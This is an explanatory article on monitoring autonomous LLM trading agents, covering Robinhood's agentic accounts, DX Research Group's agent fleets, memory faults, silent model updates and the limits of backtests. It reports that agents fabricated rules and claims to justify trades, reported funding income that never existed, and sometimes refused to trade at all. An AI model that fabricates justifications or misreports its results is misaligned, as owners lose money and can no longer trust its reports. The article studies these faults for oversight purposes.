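# Continuous monitoring and anomaly detection for autonomous AI trading agents

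## What an autonomous trading agent is and what monitoring it means

An autonomous trading agent is software that decides on trades and places them without a person approving each one. Most newer agents use a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, to choose the trades. Ordinary software around the model feeds it market data and sends its orders to a broker. Automated trading is decades old, and banks, funds and brokers have long had controls for it, but they developed those controls for programs that follow rules written in advance. A language model works from plain-English instructions and whatever text it receives at the time, so its next order is harder to predict and its mistakes are harder to trace.

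Monitoring such an agent means recording what it receives and does for as long as it trades, comparing that record with its normal behaviour, and restricting or stopping it when something is wrong. Anomaly detection is the comparison step, in which software flags behaviour that departs from the usual pattern. This is difficult because prices move all day for reasons unrelated to the agent. A week's profit or loss therefore doesn't reliably show whether the agent is working properly.

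### One turn of the loop

An agent works in turns. A timer, a price alert or a message from the owner starts a turn, which ends when the agent has acted or has found nothing to do. Robinhood, a US retail broker, lets outside agents trade through its systems. *Trading with your agent*, an early help page for the product, lists ten tools available to these agents, which show what a turn consists of.

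Suppose the owner gives the agent an example instruction from Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*: buy $100 of ROAR, a stand-in for some stock, every time the price drops 2 percent or more in one day. The account holds $1,000 in cash. The agent first calls tools that return the account's value, buying power, and open positions, and the latest quote for ROAR, which includes the previous day's closing price. These results go into the prompt, the text the model works from, along with the owner's instruction and any notes from earlier turns. Say ROAR is at $100, down 2.4 percent from the previous day's close of $102.50.

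The model then produces text that names an action, in this case buying $100 of ROAR. One tool simulates the order, which is an instruction to the broker to buy or sell, and returns any warnings. Another tool places the order. When the broker finds someone to take the other side, the resulting trade is called the fill. The fill changes the account's position to $900 and one share. An order may not fill immediately or in full, so a well-built agent checks its status before doing anything else and can cancel it if it is still open.

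Last, the agent saves a note for the next turn, such as "bought $100 of ROAR at 10:15 after a 2.4 percent fall". It needs the note because a language model doesn't carry anything over from one run to the next by itself. At 10:30, ROAR is still 2.4 percent down. If the prompt includes the note or the order history, the model can work out that it has already acted on this fall. Without either, the same facts can lead it to make the same purchase again, bringing the owner's spending to $200. Robinhood's list of tools includes one for order history but none for storing notes, so the agent presumably keeps its notes in the owner's AI software, where the broker can't see them.

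### A written rule and a standing mandate

A conventional trading algorithm could carry out the ROAR instruction in a few lines of code, but the programmer would first have to decide whether the fall is measured from yesterday's close or today's high, and whether "every time" means once a day or every time the program checks. After that, the same inputs produce the same order, and a reviewer can work out what the program would do at any price without running it. An agent makes these decisions again in each turn and may decide differently from one day to the next. Even identical prompts can produce different orders, because language models usually generate text with some randomness and the provider may replace the model with a newer version.

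In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert, an executive at FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, describes AI agents as systems that plan, decide and act "without predefined rules or logic programming". This description fits the model's choice better than the whole system. The code that fetches quotes still follows fixed rules, and so does the broker's software when it rejects an order for more money than the account holds. The line between agents and other trading software is also not perfectly sharp, because trading firms use statistical models trained on past prices, and nobody can read the "rule" such a model follows.

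The difference is clearest when instructions are broad. An article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, describes a hypothetical executive who tells an agent to keep shares in their employer below 25 percent of a £1 million portfolio. The executive owns £250,000 of these shares and moves £200,000 of cash into an account that the agent does not monitor. The shares now make up 31 percent of what the agent measures, so it sells, although neither the price nor the instruction has changed. The article acknowledges that a plain formula would have done the same. A sale is harder to check when the instruction is to manage the exposure "prudently", considering tax, liquidity needs and the rest of the portfolio, because there is no formula to check it against.

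Much of the monitoring of a conventional algorithm consists of checking whether the code did what its rule requires. For an agent with a broad mandate, the monitor must instead rely mainly on comparing new behaviour with a baseline, which is a record of the agent's normal behaviour.

### Trading terms in one small account

An agent trading the same $1,000 account orders 8 shares of ROAR when the quote is $100. The price moves slightly before the order arrives, so it fills at $100.10. The difference is 10 basis points, or 80 cents on this order. A basis point is one hundredth of one percent. An agent that loses 10 basis points this way on a trade the size of its whole account, once every trading day, gives up about 22 percent of its money over a year of 250 trading days, before any gain or loss on the shares.

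After the fill, the account holds $199.20 in cash and 8 shares. ROAR climbs to $110, bringing the account to $1,079.20, then drops to $95, bringing it to $959.20. The owner has lost about 4 percent of the starting balance, but the drawdown, the fall from the account's highest point so far, is 11 percent. People who run trading agents often set their limits on drawdown because it includes the loss of earlier gains, which a comparison with the starting balance leaves out.

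Leverage means holding a position larger than the money behind it. Suppose the agent uses the $1,000 as collateral for a position of 50 shares at $100, worth $5,000. The leverage is five to one, so each 1 percent fall in the price takes 5 percent of the account, and a fall to $80 would use up the collateral. Brokers and exchanges force the position closed somewhat before that point, which is called liquidation. If the lender requires collateral of at least 5 percent of the position's value, liquidation comes at about $84.21, and roughly $210 of the original $1,000 remains. The owner of the 8 unleveraged shares would have $873 at that price and, unlike the leveraged owner, would still hold the shares if ROAR recovered the next morning. A monitor that needs an hour to raise an alert may therefore be fast enough for the unleveraged account but too slow to help the leveraged one.

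Paper trading is trading at live market prices with simulated money. An owner can watch the agent's decisions without risking money, but the fills are simulated too. A simulator that fills every order at the quoted price would have recorded $800 for the 8 shares and left out the 80 cents.

### Robinhood's agentic accounts

Robinhood offers the best-documented case of ordinary people using such agents. In its launch post of May 27, 2026, Robinhood (2026) invited customers to connect their own AI agents through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI software to outside services. Compatible platforms include Claude Code, ChatGPT and Grok. Chief financial officer Shiv Verma told an investor conference that the first version was for developers and "AI-native" users, according to Barchart's *Robinhood markets bets on agentic AI trading as assets climb*. At first the agents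 could trade only shares, but the consumer-finance site Finder has since listed options and crypto as well.

The customer opens and funds a separate account, and the agent can trade only with the money in it. But according to the Robinhood overview, a connected agent can read the positions, balances and order history of all the customer's accounts. The customer gets a phone notification whenever the agent trades, can follow a live feed of its activity, and can disconnect it with one tap.

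In the same launch post, Robinhood promises that customers "maintain oversight over their agents 24/7" but warns that AI-driven strategies "may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time". It also says that it does not supervise, monitor or audit the outside agents, and it leaves customers to make sure that their agents are operating as intended. The warning is meant to limit the company's liability and is not a measured finding, but it describes the arrangement fairly, because the notice arrives after the trade and a person has to be available to read it. The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* reported the warning alongside FINRA's concerns, including that agents may act without human approval or go beyond what the user intended.

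Customers signed up anyway, and Robinhood counted more than 70,000 agentic accounts by early July, The Information reported. On September 29, when it announced a version built into its own app, Robinhood (2026) said that over 150,000 customers had such accounts. On the October 27 earnings call, chief executive Vlad Tenev said that customers held more than $250 million in agentic accounts, according to 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese-language report on the call.

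These are small sums for Robinhood. Its October operating data showed 28.9 million funded customers and $383 billion in assets (Robinhood, 2026), so about one customer in two hundred had an agentic account, and those accounts held less than a tenth of one percent of the assets. Dividing the $250 million by the September count of customers with agentic accounts gives around $1,700 each. Many of them are probably trying out the agents with money they can afford to lose, so a few months without trouble would not prove that the agents are safe.

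Robinhood says that agents use its tools nearly 30 million times a day, or about 200 calls per customer. Most of those tools look up a price, a balance or an order, so the figure is not a count of trades, although Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, wrote that agents were "transacting" that often. The figure does indicate how much activity a monitor would have to read.

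The September version removes the technical hurdle, since the customer names an agent, picks a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, and types instructions in the app. Roberts described it as open to all of the roughly 29 million customers from that week, but the company wrote in its post that it was "coming soon" to eligible US customers. By the October call, Tenev described it as available, though at an early stage. By default, the customer must approve each trade, but they can switch this off at any time. Finder notes that trade approvals for outside agents were still rolling out. Robinhood also announced Loops, which are standing instructions that an agent carries out repeatedly, overnight if the customer likes.

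According to Roberts, customers of eToro, Public and Coinbase can also connect agents. There is less evidence about professional firms. Ruppert lists "trade execution agents" among the types that FINRA's member firms are beginning to explore, but doesn't say how many firms use them or with how much money.

### Pre-trade checks, live monitoring and periodic review

Three kinds of control apply to an agent like this. One is the pre-trade check, a fixed rule in code that can reject an order before it reaches the market. For the $1,000 account, the rules might allow no order above $200 and no more than five orders a day. The result doesn't depend on how plausible the model's reasoning was. But the check only enforces limits that someone thought of in advance, so an agent that buys $100 of ROAR every day for a bad reason would pass.

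Live monitoring follows orders, positions and behaviour while the agent trades. It uses detectors, which are rules or statistical tests that examine what has already happened and raise an alert, for instance when the agent has bought ROAR seven times in a week against a baseline of once. The alert may go to a person, and it may also trip a circuit breaker, an automatic rule that restricts or halts trading when a set limit is crossed, such as a drawdown of 10 percent. The system should also have a kill switch for emergencies, which immediately cancels the agent's open orders and blocks new ones. Live monitoring can catch patterns that no single order reveals, but usually only after some of the orders have filled, and it will sometimes raise false alarms.

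In a periodic review, people check the record at set intervals, perhaps monthly, to see whether the agent still does what its owner wanted and whether the limits still make sense. This is slow, but it is the only one of these controls that lets people ask questions nobody thought to program.

Robinhood's product has parts of this. The separate account is the firmest safeguard, because an agent that buys shares outright cannot lose more than the customer paid in. The approval setting requires a person to approve each order, so while it is on, the software is not strictly a trading agent. The phone notifications and activity feed provide information for live monitoring, but the customer has to spot any anomalies. According to the Mondaq article, preventing an agent's next order does not necessarily cancel one the broker already has. This limit applies to Robinhood's disconnect button and to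 any other broker's.

These controls also differ in timing. A point-in-time review examines the agent at one moment. Examples are a pre-launch test, an annual validation and a backtest, which replays a strategy on past prices and has well-known limits. Periodic review repeats such examinations at intervals. Ongoing oversight runs as long as the agent trades and can lead to action at any moment. Its core is live monitoring, which also covers the orders that the pre-trade checks reject. An agent that makes 200 tool calls a day makes about 6,000 between monthly reviews. If its provider changes the model on the second day, the reviewers learn of the effect four weeks later. Ongoing oversight cannot replace the reviews, though, because somebody has to examine the agent and decide what counts as normal before a detector can report a departure from it.

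## How faults build up while an agent keeps trading

A trading agent can work well at launch and go wrong weeks later even if nobody has changed its code. Prices may start to move differently, the agent's notes may fill with mistakes, or the language model's supplier may replace it with a new version. The agent keeps placing orders, and most of them look normal individually. Much of the evidence on how this happens comes from one company, the DX Research Group, which has run several thousand crypto-trading agents and published what they did.

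### Two fleets of agents

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis et al., 2026) describes two fleets of agents that DX built and ran. In both, customers chose settings such as risk and trade size on a scale of one to five and wrote a strategy in plain language. The agents then traded on their own.

| | DX Terminal Pro | DXAP |
|---|---|---|
| Dates (2026) | February 26 to March 18 | June 8 to August 15, and still running |
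| Agents | 3,505 | 500 to 599 in total, 91 to 117 active at once |
| Market | 12 memecoins | About 100 perpetuals on Hyperliquid |
| Money | 4,984 ether, all real | Mostly simulated, $10,000 per account |
| Model | Qwen3-235B | Mostly qwen3.7-plus |
| Activity | 7.5 million turns, about 300,000 blockchain actions | 231,638 turns, 14,596 fills |

The first fleet traded memecoins, which are crypto tokens with no business behind them, and paid 2.3 percent in fees on every trade. Each agent had to buy, sell or "observe" (do nothing) about every five minutes. The second fleet traded perpetuals on the crypto exchange Hyperliquid. A perpetual is a contract that follows the price of a coin or another asset, never expires and lets the trader use leverage.

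Only 6 of the second fleet's 19 users traded real money, in positions of $14 to $2,000, and the study analyses their trades together with the simulated ones. The simulator filled every order at exactly the market price and liquidated positions about twice as late as the exchange would have. It also left out funding, the regular payments between holders of perpetuals that keep the contract's price close to the asset's. Losses would probably have been larger with real money.

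DX operated both fleets and wrote the study, so it has an interest in how the results look, but it does disclose that the second fleet lost money and that it had to retract three of its earlier findings. Anyone can look up the first fleet's trades on a public blockchain, but DX gives outsiders only aggregate data for the second. DX describes the study as a six-month record, but the fleets traded for only 90 days in total, with a gap of more than eleven weeks between them, and no agent's history is longer than about ten weeks.

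### The market changes and the strategy does not

Suppose an owner sets an agent's leverage at five to one in a quiet month. When prices swing more widely, the same leverage makes the position much riskier. The agent is still following its instructions, so a check of each order against them would find nothing wrong.

The second DX fleet traded this way. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six equal groups by how much the asset's price had been moving from hour to hour on the day before the agent bought or sold. A typical hourly move was 0.31 percent in the calmest group and 1.75 percent in the most volatile, yet the median leverage was five to one in all six. At that leverage, a typical hour changes the collateral behind a position by about 1.5 percent in the calmest group and almost 9 percent in the most volatile. Between those two groups, liquidations rose from 0.7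 percent of positions to 4.3 percent, and the median loss grew from about 11 basis points to 98.

Leverage depended on the risk setting the owner picked and hardly at all on the market. The comparison covers different assets on different days, so it doesn't follow any one agent as its market became more volatile. Still, agents that use the same leverage in calm and volatile markets are unlikely to reduce it when a calm market becomes volatile.

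### Saved notes go wrong

The notes an agent saves for later turns can be wrong, and a wrong note looks the same as a correct one in the next prompt. Suppose the agent buys $100 of ROAR after a fall, the price recovers the next morning, and the agent saves the lesson "ROAR recovers after falls". One trade is too little evidence for that lesson, but the next prompt includes it alongside the live price and the owner's instruction, and the model may give it just as much weight. If the agent buys again because of the note and the trade happens to make money, it adds a second note that seems to confirm the first.

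*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) studied agents on eight sets of tasks and found that reusing lessons from earlier runs without checking them can make an agent perform worse. It proposes linking each lesson to the full record of the run it came from so that the agent can recheck the evidence, though the lesson may still be wrong. In a pilot study of agents that use software tools, *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) found that outdated records did significant harm in one of several memory designs. Correct records didn't guarantee correct actions either. In one set of tests, the text given to the model contained the right value in 55 cases, but the model acted on it in only 30.

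In the second DX fleet, agents that wrote to their memory more often tended to have worse results, though the correlation was weak (-0.200). This doesn't prove that the notes caused the losses, because an agent that is losing money may have more to write about.

One agent ran 31 of its 32 positions under deleted strategy text and was still citing that text three weeks later. Barton and colleagues count this as a memory fault, so the old text presumably survived in the agent's notes. The settings page would have given the owner no reason to suspect that the agent was following a different strategy. Other agents reported income from funding payments, which the simulator never made.

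Tidying the notes doesn't reliably help. The agents periodically rewrote their memory files to shorten them. These rewrites made up about two thirds of the second fleet's 77,269 memory operations, but 40 percent of the rewrites made the file longer. A mistaken entry can survive many rewrites, and each one makes the source of the mistake harder to trace. The files can also become longer than an owner is likely to read. The agent in *AllPath* (2026), which revises its own notes, had saved 141 lessons by its developers' data cutoff.

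DX had already run into this problem with its first fleet. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) report in *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* that older text retrieved from memory often led the model to make more things up, because prices and instructions had since changed. They therefore limited the memory mostly to recent facts with a labelled source. They also note that a false rule can cost money repeatedly, because the agent pays fees each time it acts on the rule and its memory then reinforces it.

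### The agent's holdings and the broker's records disagree

An agent orders 8 shares of ROAR and receives only 5, but saves the note "bought 8 shares". When it later decides to sell everything, it orders the broker to sell 8. If the account allows short selling (selling borrowed shares), the broker carries out the order and the account owes 3 shares. The agent's record can also stop matching the broker's when someone else transfers assets into the account, or when a restart erases part of the agent's memory.

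Both happened to an agent called Lobstar Wilde. On February 22, 2026, it sent a stranger its entire holding of a crypto token, worth about $250,000 by its own estimate, instead of a tip of roughly $300. A few days earlier, its developer, the OpenAI employee Nik Pash, had given it a social-media account and a crypto wallet with $50,000. Strangers then created a token named after it and gave the agent 5 percent of the supply, about 52 million tokens. The agent began regularly buying small amounts of the token and sending them to people who asked for money.

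In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash (pashpashpash) traces the mistake to a crash. The agent's session stopped working because the name of a tool call exceeded a 200-character limit, and Pash had to start a new one. The software normally prompts the model to save important facts before shortening a long conversation, but the crash prevented this. Pash then told the agent to read its old conversations, and it recovered the habit of giving tokens away but not the fact that it already owned 52 million of them.

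Soon afterwards, someone asked the agent for 4 SOL (about $320 in cryptocurrency) to pay for an uncle's medical treatment. The agent bought roughly $300 of the token and only then checked its balance. It treated the whole balance of 52 million tokens as the new purchase and sent it all. Checking the balance before the purchase as well would have exposed the error.

Other accounts blame a misread request instead. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) describes the agent as "misreading a plain-language instruction". The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, gives the same cause, but an AI wrote its summary. Pash's explanation is more convincing because he had access to the agent's files and logs, and because it explains why the agent sent exactly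 what it owned. A misread request could have produced any wrong amount. His explanation is still one developer's account of his own system, and SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* repeats it without adding independent evidence.

The size of the loss is also uncertain. SolanaFloor values the tokens at $441,000 and Pash at roughly $450,000, both well above the agent's own figure. The recipient sold them within about fifteen minutes and reportedly got only around $40,000, probably because there were too few buyers for so many tokens at once.

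One wrong record can affect a whole portfolio. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) replayed a month of prices for about 100 large US stocks and gave two types of agent $5,000 each. They corrupted one component of an agent at a time and compared the result with an undisturbed run. An agent that followed a fixed series of steps lost 61 percent when it had false information about its holdings, but gained 0.9 percent when undisturbed. A more flexible agent with a different false record gained 1.9 percent instead of 7.8 percent. It fell behind gradually, with no large loss on any one day.

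In another run, the flexible agent earned 9.8 percent with false information about its holdings and 7.8 percent without it. The error led it to take larger and more concentrated positions, which happened to be profitable that month. An owner watching only the profit would have seen no sign of a problem. The experiment covered a single month and left out trading fees. It is good evidence of how far an error can spread through an agent's decisions, but because the researchers introduced the errors on purpose, it doesn't show how often such errors occur.

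### Small edits to rules and prompts add up

Owners and developers keep adjusting their agents. DX revised the prompt for its first fleet 24 times in the roughly three weeks before launch, and Barton and colleagues measured the effects of some edits. When the prompt said in its eighth paragraph that every trade costs 2.3 percent in fees, the agents cited the fees in 3 percent of their written reasoning. The next version had the same sentence in the first paragraph, and the share rose to 74 percent. This mattered because many agents in the same round of testing had refused to trade at all due to the fees.

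Another edit backfired. The developers wanted agents with a low activity setting to trade less, so they gave each setting a rough minimum share of turns in which the agent should do nothing. The model treated these minimums as targets, and agents at the highest setting traded in only 8.3 percent of turns, compared with 10.7 percent at the middle setting. Some agents also treated permission to put "up to 33%" of the money into one token as a target and tried to return to that share every turn.

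The effect of an edit also depends on the software around the model. In the first fleet, the activity setting limited how often an agent traded, even if its owner's strategy text called for more trades. In the second fleet, the text routinely overrode the setting. An owner who adds "act quickly on every opportunity" could therefore see little change in the first fleet and a burst of trading in the second.

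If each edit passes its own quick test, nobody may notice that twenty edits have made the agent behave very differently from the one reviewers approved. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, has warned firms about this risk. The DX tests show that single edits can have large effects, but not how edits add up in a live agent, because DX froze the prompt during the first fleet's 21 days of trading.

### The provider changes the model

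Most owners rent the model from a provider, which can replace the model, its built-in instructions or the computers it runs on without the owner doing anything. A prompt that the owner tuned before the change may then lead to different trades.

Sometimes a model change is public but easy to miss. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found in *Silent Updates* that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used the same model name, "deepseek-chat", for ten successive releases in nineteen months. DeepSeek listed them in its release notes, but software that requested "deepseek-chat" would have received each new model automatically. Five of the nine providers in the study document fixed version names, which let an owner avoid these automatic upgrades. None of the nine gives outsiders a way to verify which model is answering.

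*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to look for changes in model services from the outside. Every hour for more than four months, the researchers sent the single letter "x" to 189 services and recorded the probabilities each model assigned to possible next words. These probabilities always fluctuate a little, but a large, lasting jump suggests something behind the service has changed. The researchers found 37 suspected changes at 29 services, or slightly less than one per service per year.

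All but three of the suspected changes affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and many companies host. The researchers detected no changes in the 19 OpenAI services they followed. They could not tell whether a change came from a new model or new hardware. No provider confirmed a specific change, although one, Nebius, replied that it makes changes regularly.

A fault may also affect only some of an agent's turns. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites a case in which routing errors at a provider affected up to 16 percent of requests. An agent affected by such errors would behave normally most of the time, and an owner who repeated a suspicious prompt would probably get a normal answer.

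Neither Chauvin and colleagues nor Abraham and Bucknall examined how a change affected an agent's trades. One DX experiment suggests that such a change might not show up in profits. Barton and colleagues gave three models 416 recorded trading situations and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions. But when the researchers repeated a situation, Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35 percent of cases, and the two Qwen models in 90 to 95 percent. Switching between Claude Fable 5 and either Qwen model would greatly change how consistent an agent's trades were, while its returns stayed about the same.

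### Small losses repeat

Over four days in August, the median completed trade in the second DX fleet lost 0.094 percent, while the median for a sample of human traders on the same exchange was a gain of 0.002 percent. One loss of that size looks like bad luck, but the agents typically held a position for about two hours, so such losses could come several times a day. They would add up like the 10 basis points lost on each fill in the $1,000 account, although no single loss would trigger a per-trade loss limit.

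From June 8 to July 26, the fleet lost $217,000, most of it simulated money. Barton and colleagues calculate that it would have lost $148,000 without fees, so fees account for about a third of the loss and poor trading for the rest.

However, liquidations caused most of the fleet's gross losses, meaning the sum of all losing trades before subtracting any gains. Of the 6,400 closed positions, 205 (3.2 percent) ended in liquidation, and these accounted for 74 percent of gross losses. An owner of one of these agents would have had reason to watch for a slow decline, but even more reason to watch for a large loss on a single leveraged position.

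### Whether faults develop gradually

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) estimates how quickly agents "drift", or gradually get worse. It uses a simulation of groups of agents working on business tasks, including financial analysis. The simulated agents changed detectably after a median of 73 interactions, and their decline sped up as they continued. Rath did not observe any running agents, so the results depend on how he modelled their behaviour, and owners can't use them to predict when a real trading agent will start to fail.

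In the first DX fleet, the share of trades for which the agent gave fabricated claims fell from 13.3 percent to 6.1 percent over three weeks. DX had frozen the model and the prompt template, so its own edits can't explain the fall. Owners could still rewrite their strategies, and the mix of agents trading may have changed as some ran low on money. The study doesn't separate these explanations.

The improvement was also limited to trades. When agents chose to do nothing, 41 to 54 percent of those turns contained fabrications throughout the three weeks. Doing nothing was the most common choice, and even agents at the highest activity setting traded in only about 17 percent of turns. A monitor that checked only the reasoning behind trades would have recorded a falling error rate and missed most of the fabrications.

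Other faults do their damage within hours or minutes. In 2012, long before language-model agents, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes after faulty software sent a flood of orders. In DX's tests before the first launch, the market's rules periodically removed the weakest token, which made its price crash. The rules also compensated the token's holders, so holding could be better than selling. The agents saw the crash, misjudged the compensation and placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours.

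A fault can also exist for some time before it loses any money. Lobstar Wilde lacked the correct figure for its balance from the moment it restarted, but this did no harm until it next gave tokens away, when a single transfer emptied its holding. High leverage can likewise be harmless for weeks and then ruin an account on the first volatile day.

No published study of trading agents running with real money appears to have recorded when each fault started, when it first affected an order and when someone noticed. Researchers would need these records to find out how faults begin. Without them, there is no reliable figure for how long an owner usually has between the start of a fault and the first serious loss.

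## What a one-time review can and cannot show

An owner can examine a trading agent thoroughly before it starts trading, and again every quarter or year. Each kind of review covers a particular question and can miss faults outside it. Even a clean result applies only to the agent, the model and the market as they were on the day of the review.

### The usual reviews

A backtest shows whether a strategy would have made money in the past. The reviewer gives the agent old market data one day at a time and calculates the profit from its orders. Years of trading take only hours to test, and the data can include a crash the live agent has never traded through. But a backtest tests the agent's decisions and leaves out most of the system around them. *AllPath*'s developer lists twenty incidents that no backtest could have shown, such as strategies left unmonitored for days.

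In a replay of recorded situations, the reviewer reruns prompts saved from real turns, usually with a new model or changed instructions. This shows whether the new version would choose differently in the same situation. DX replayed 3,000 saved situations to compare prompts before its first launch. Replays can be cheap. Barton and colleagues paid $8.25 to run their 416 situations through qwen3.7-plus and $203.61 to run them through Claude Fable 5. However, the agent's choices in a replay don't affect the situations that follow, so Barton and colleagues warn that their replay results are not evidence about live profits. The reviewer also has to run each situation several times, since the model may answer differently each time. According to *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), this can happen even with the model's randomness setting at zero, because of small differences in how the hardware does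 the arithmetic.

Paper trading shows what the agent does in today's market. Future prices cannot leak into the test because they don't exist yet. The profit is less reliable, both because simulators leave out some costs and because nearly identical setups can produce different results. In DX's tests, identical prompt templates produced results about $3,500 apart. In another comparison, two copies of an agent differed only in running 15 minutes apart, yet one lost $88 and the other gained $21.

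A pre-launch test shows whether the whole system does what its builders intended in the situations they thought to try. Barton and colleagues report that in such tests, DX's agents at first justified 57 percent of their sell decisions with invented rules, such as "Hierarchy rule #2". After DX removed law-like wording from the prompt and told the model that its earlier decisions were not precedents, the share fell to 3 percent. Despite this good test result, the live agents still justified some of their trades with fabricated claims.

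In an annual validation, reviewers assess whether the agent should keep trading in its current form. They have a year of real orders and can examine the strategy, the limits and every change since the last validation. EU rules require firms that use trading algorithms to assess themselves every year.

### How later information gets into a backtest

A backtest is fair only if the agent sees nothing from after the moment of its decision. Backtests that include news often break this rule. Suppose a company reports good earnings at 4:05 p.m., five minutes after the New York market closes. A backtest that matches news to prices by date pairs the headline with that day's closing price, so the agent can buy at a price set before the news came out.

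*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) measured the effect with a simple rule that buys a stock after good company news and bets against it after bad news. With headlines matched by date, the rule earned 32 basis points per trade on 2026 data. When Wang released each headline only after its publication time and traded at the next opening price, the same rule lost 6.7 basis points per trade. Most of the difference came from 178 headlines that appeared after the market closed.

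The model's memory is harder to control, because training text from 2023 describes what happened in 2022. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, whether individual stocks had risen or fallen over 20-day periods in 2022. It was right 75 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for always giving the more common answer. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) cites an earlier test in which GPT-4o recalled closing values of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, to within 1 percent. GPT-4o's errors were much larger for dates after its training data ended.

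It is less clear how much this memory inflates profits. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran five published agents on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. They chose two six-month periods with similar market gains, 13.8 percent in 2021 and 13.4 percent in 2024. The agents' total returns were 50 to 72 percent lower in the later period. This fits the idea that memory had helped them, but the two periods could differ in many other ways.

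Wang's results suggest that a model may have memorized market history without using it in its forecasts. GPT-5.6 Luna's forecasts were no better when Wang showed it the real stock names than when he hid them. A reviewer can't assume the same of another model or prompt. Testing on dates after the model's training data ends is safer, but for a recent model this leaves only a few months.

### What 18 studies reported

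In *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked how well 18 studies of language-model traders documented six issues that can make a test misleading. Some issues did not apply to every study, for example when a study proposed a design without testing it.

| What a study should document | Studies it applies to | Fully | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When each piece of information became available | 14 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
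| What the model may remember of the test period | 16 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| How the researchers chose the assets | 14 | 0 | 11 | 3 |
| Trading costs | 14 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| How they chose the settings, and how much repeated runs differ | 16 | 0 | 15 | 1 |
| Results in different market conditions | 14 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

The last row is uncertain because the review's text counts only four studies as complete and rates two of the six, FinCon and TiMi, as partial.

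Some of the gaps could easily make an agent look better than it is. FinMem, which describes an agent with a layered memory, chose the agent's risk setting based on which one earned the most during the test itself. FinCon considered only stocks with more than 800 news articles across the training and test periods combined, so news coverage during the test period helped decide which stocks were tested. Most of the tests were also short. Of ten studies that used real market prices and gave complete dates, eight ran no continuous test of a year or longer.

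Xu and colleagues picked the studies by hand and refined their criteria as they went, so the counts don't describe the whole field. They also measured what the studies reported, not whether the results were wrong. A study that doesn't mention costs may still have handled them properly, but an owner deciding whether to trust such an agent with money has no way to check.

### Why profit over a review period is weak evidence

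Profit alone reveals little about skill, even when it comes from a backtest without leaks or a quarter of real trading. The usual measure is the Sharpe ratio, which is a strategy's average return above what cash would have earned, divided by the standard deviation of its returns, a measure of how much they vary. If an agent earns 12 percent a year on average, cash earns 4 percent, and the agent's yearly returns have a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, its annual Sharpe ratio is (12 − 4) / 16 = 0.5.

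A reviewer can only estimate the true ratio, S, from the agent's record. After T years, the standard error of the estimate, its typical distance from the true ratio, is about 1/√T. After one year the standard error is about 1, twice the ratio of the agent in the example.

Now the reviewer wants to know whether S is above zero, and accepts a 5 percent chance of approving an agent whose true ratio is zero. The estimate must then be at least 1.645 standard errors above zero. For a good agent to pass this test 80 percent of the time, its true ratio must be another 0.842 standard errors higher. So S has to equal (1.645 + 0.842)/√T, which gives the number of years needed:

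T ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² / S² ≈ 6.2 / S²

An agent with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 needs a track record of about 6 years, and one with a ratio of 0.5 needs about 25 years. SharpeR's *Power calculations for Sharpe ratio tests* documents a software package with a function for this kind of calculation.

A quarter is far too short to tell a skilled agent from an unskilled one. An agent with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1 beats cash in about 69 percent of quarters, compared with 50 percent for an agent with no skill.

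Wang's backtests, each of roughly a year, show the same uncertainty. The 95 percent interval around a run's Sharpe ratio was typically 3.9 units wide, almost exactly as the standard error formula predicts. Two runs of the same model in the same market, differing only in random seed, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst of the six models in 2026 were only 8.7 points apart.

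An agent's alpha is its return minus what the market and common investing styles earned. Alpha is less noisy than the raw return, but Wang's one-year estimates of it still had a standard error of about 7.2 percentage points. An agent would have needed an alpha of around 14 percent a year to stand out from that noise, and none of the 91 runs did.

Live tests avoid leaks but are often even shorter. In *When Agents Trade*, Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) ran several agents on live prices for two months and concluded that they showed "genuine reasoning ability". The best agent on Tesla shares had an annualised Sharpe ratio of 6.47, compared with 6.00 for buying the shares and holding them. Over two months, the standard error of such a ratio is about 2.5. The gap between the two ratios is less uncertain than that, because both depended on many of the same price moves, but 0.47 is still too small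 to mean much. Buying and holding also returned more, 46.9 percent against the agent's 40.8 percent.

The formula underestimates the years needed because it assumes that returns are independent from one period to the next and roughly normally distributed. A leveraged agent may instead make many small gains and then lose everything at once. *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, by Bailey and López de Prado, gives a method for calculating how long a record such returns require.

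The formula also assumes that the reviewer tests one strategy and looks at the result once. Xu and colleagues describe a developer who tries four prompts with three memory settings each, for 12 versions in all. If all 12 are worthless and their results are independent, there is a 46 percent chance that at least one passes the 5 percent test. On average, the best of them will show a Sharpe ratio of about 1.6 in a one-year backtest. *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) offers a correction for the number of versions tried. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) reports finding no earlier study of language-model trading strategies that made such a correction, and Xu and colleagues found none among their 18.

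Checking a result repeatedly causes a similar problem. DX kept recalculating one p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if only chance were at work. It went from 0.0067 to 0.19, then down to 0.0277, so the conclusion depended on the day someone checked. Sequential tests, which are designed for repeated checks, avoid this problem.

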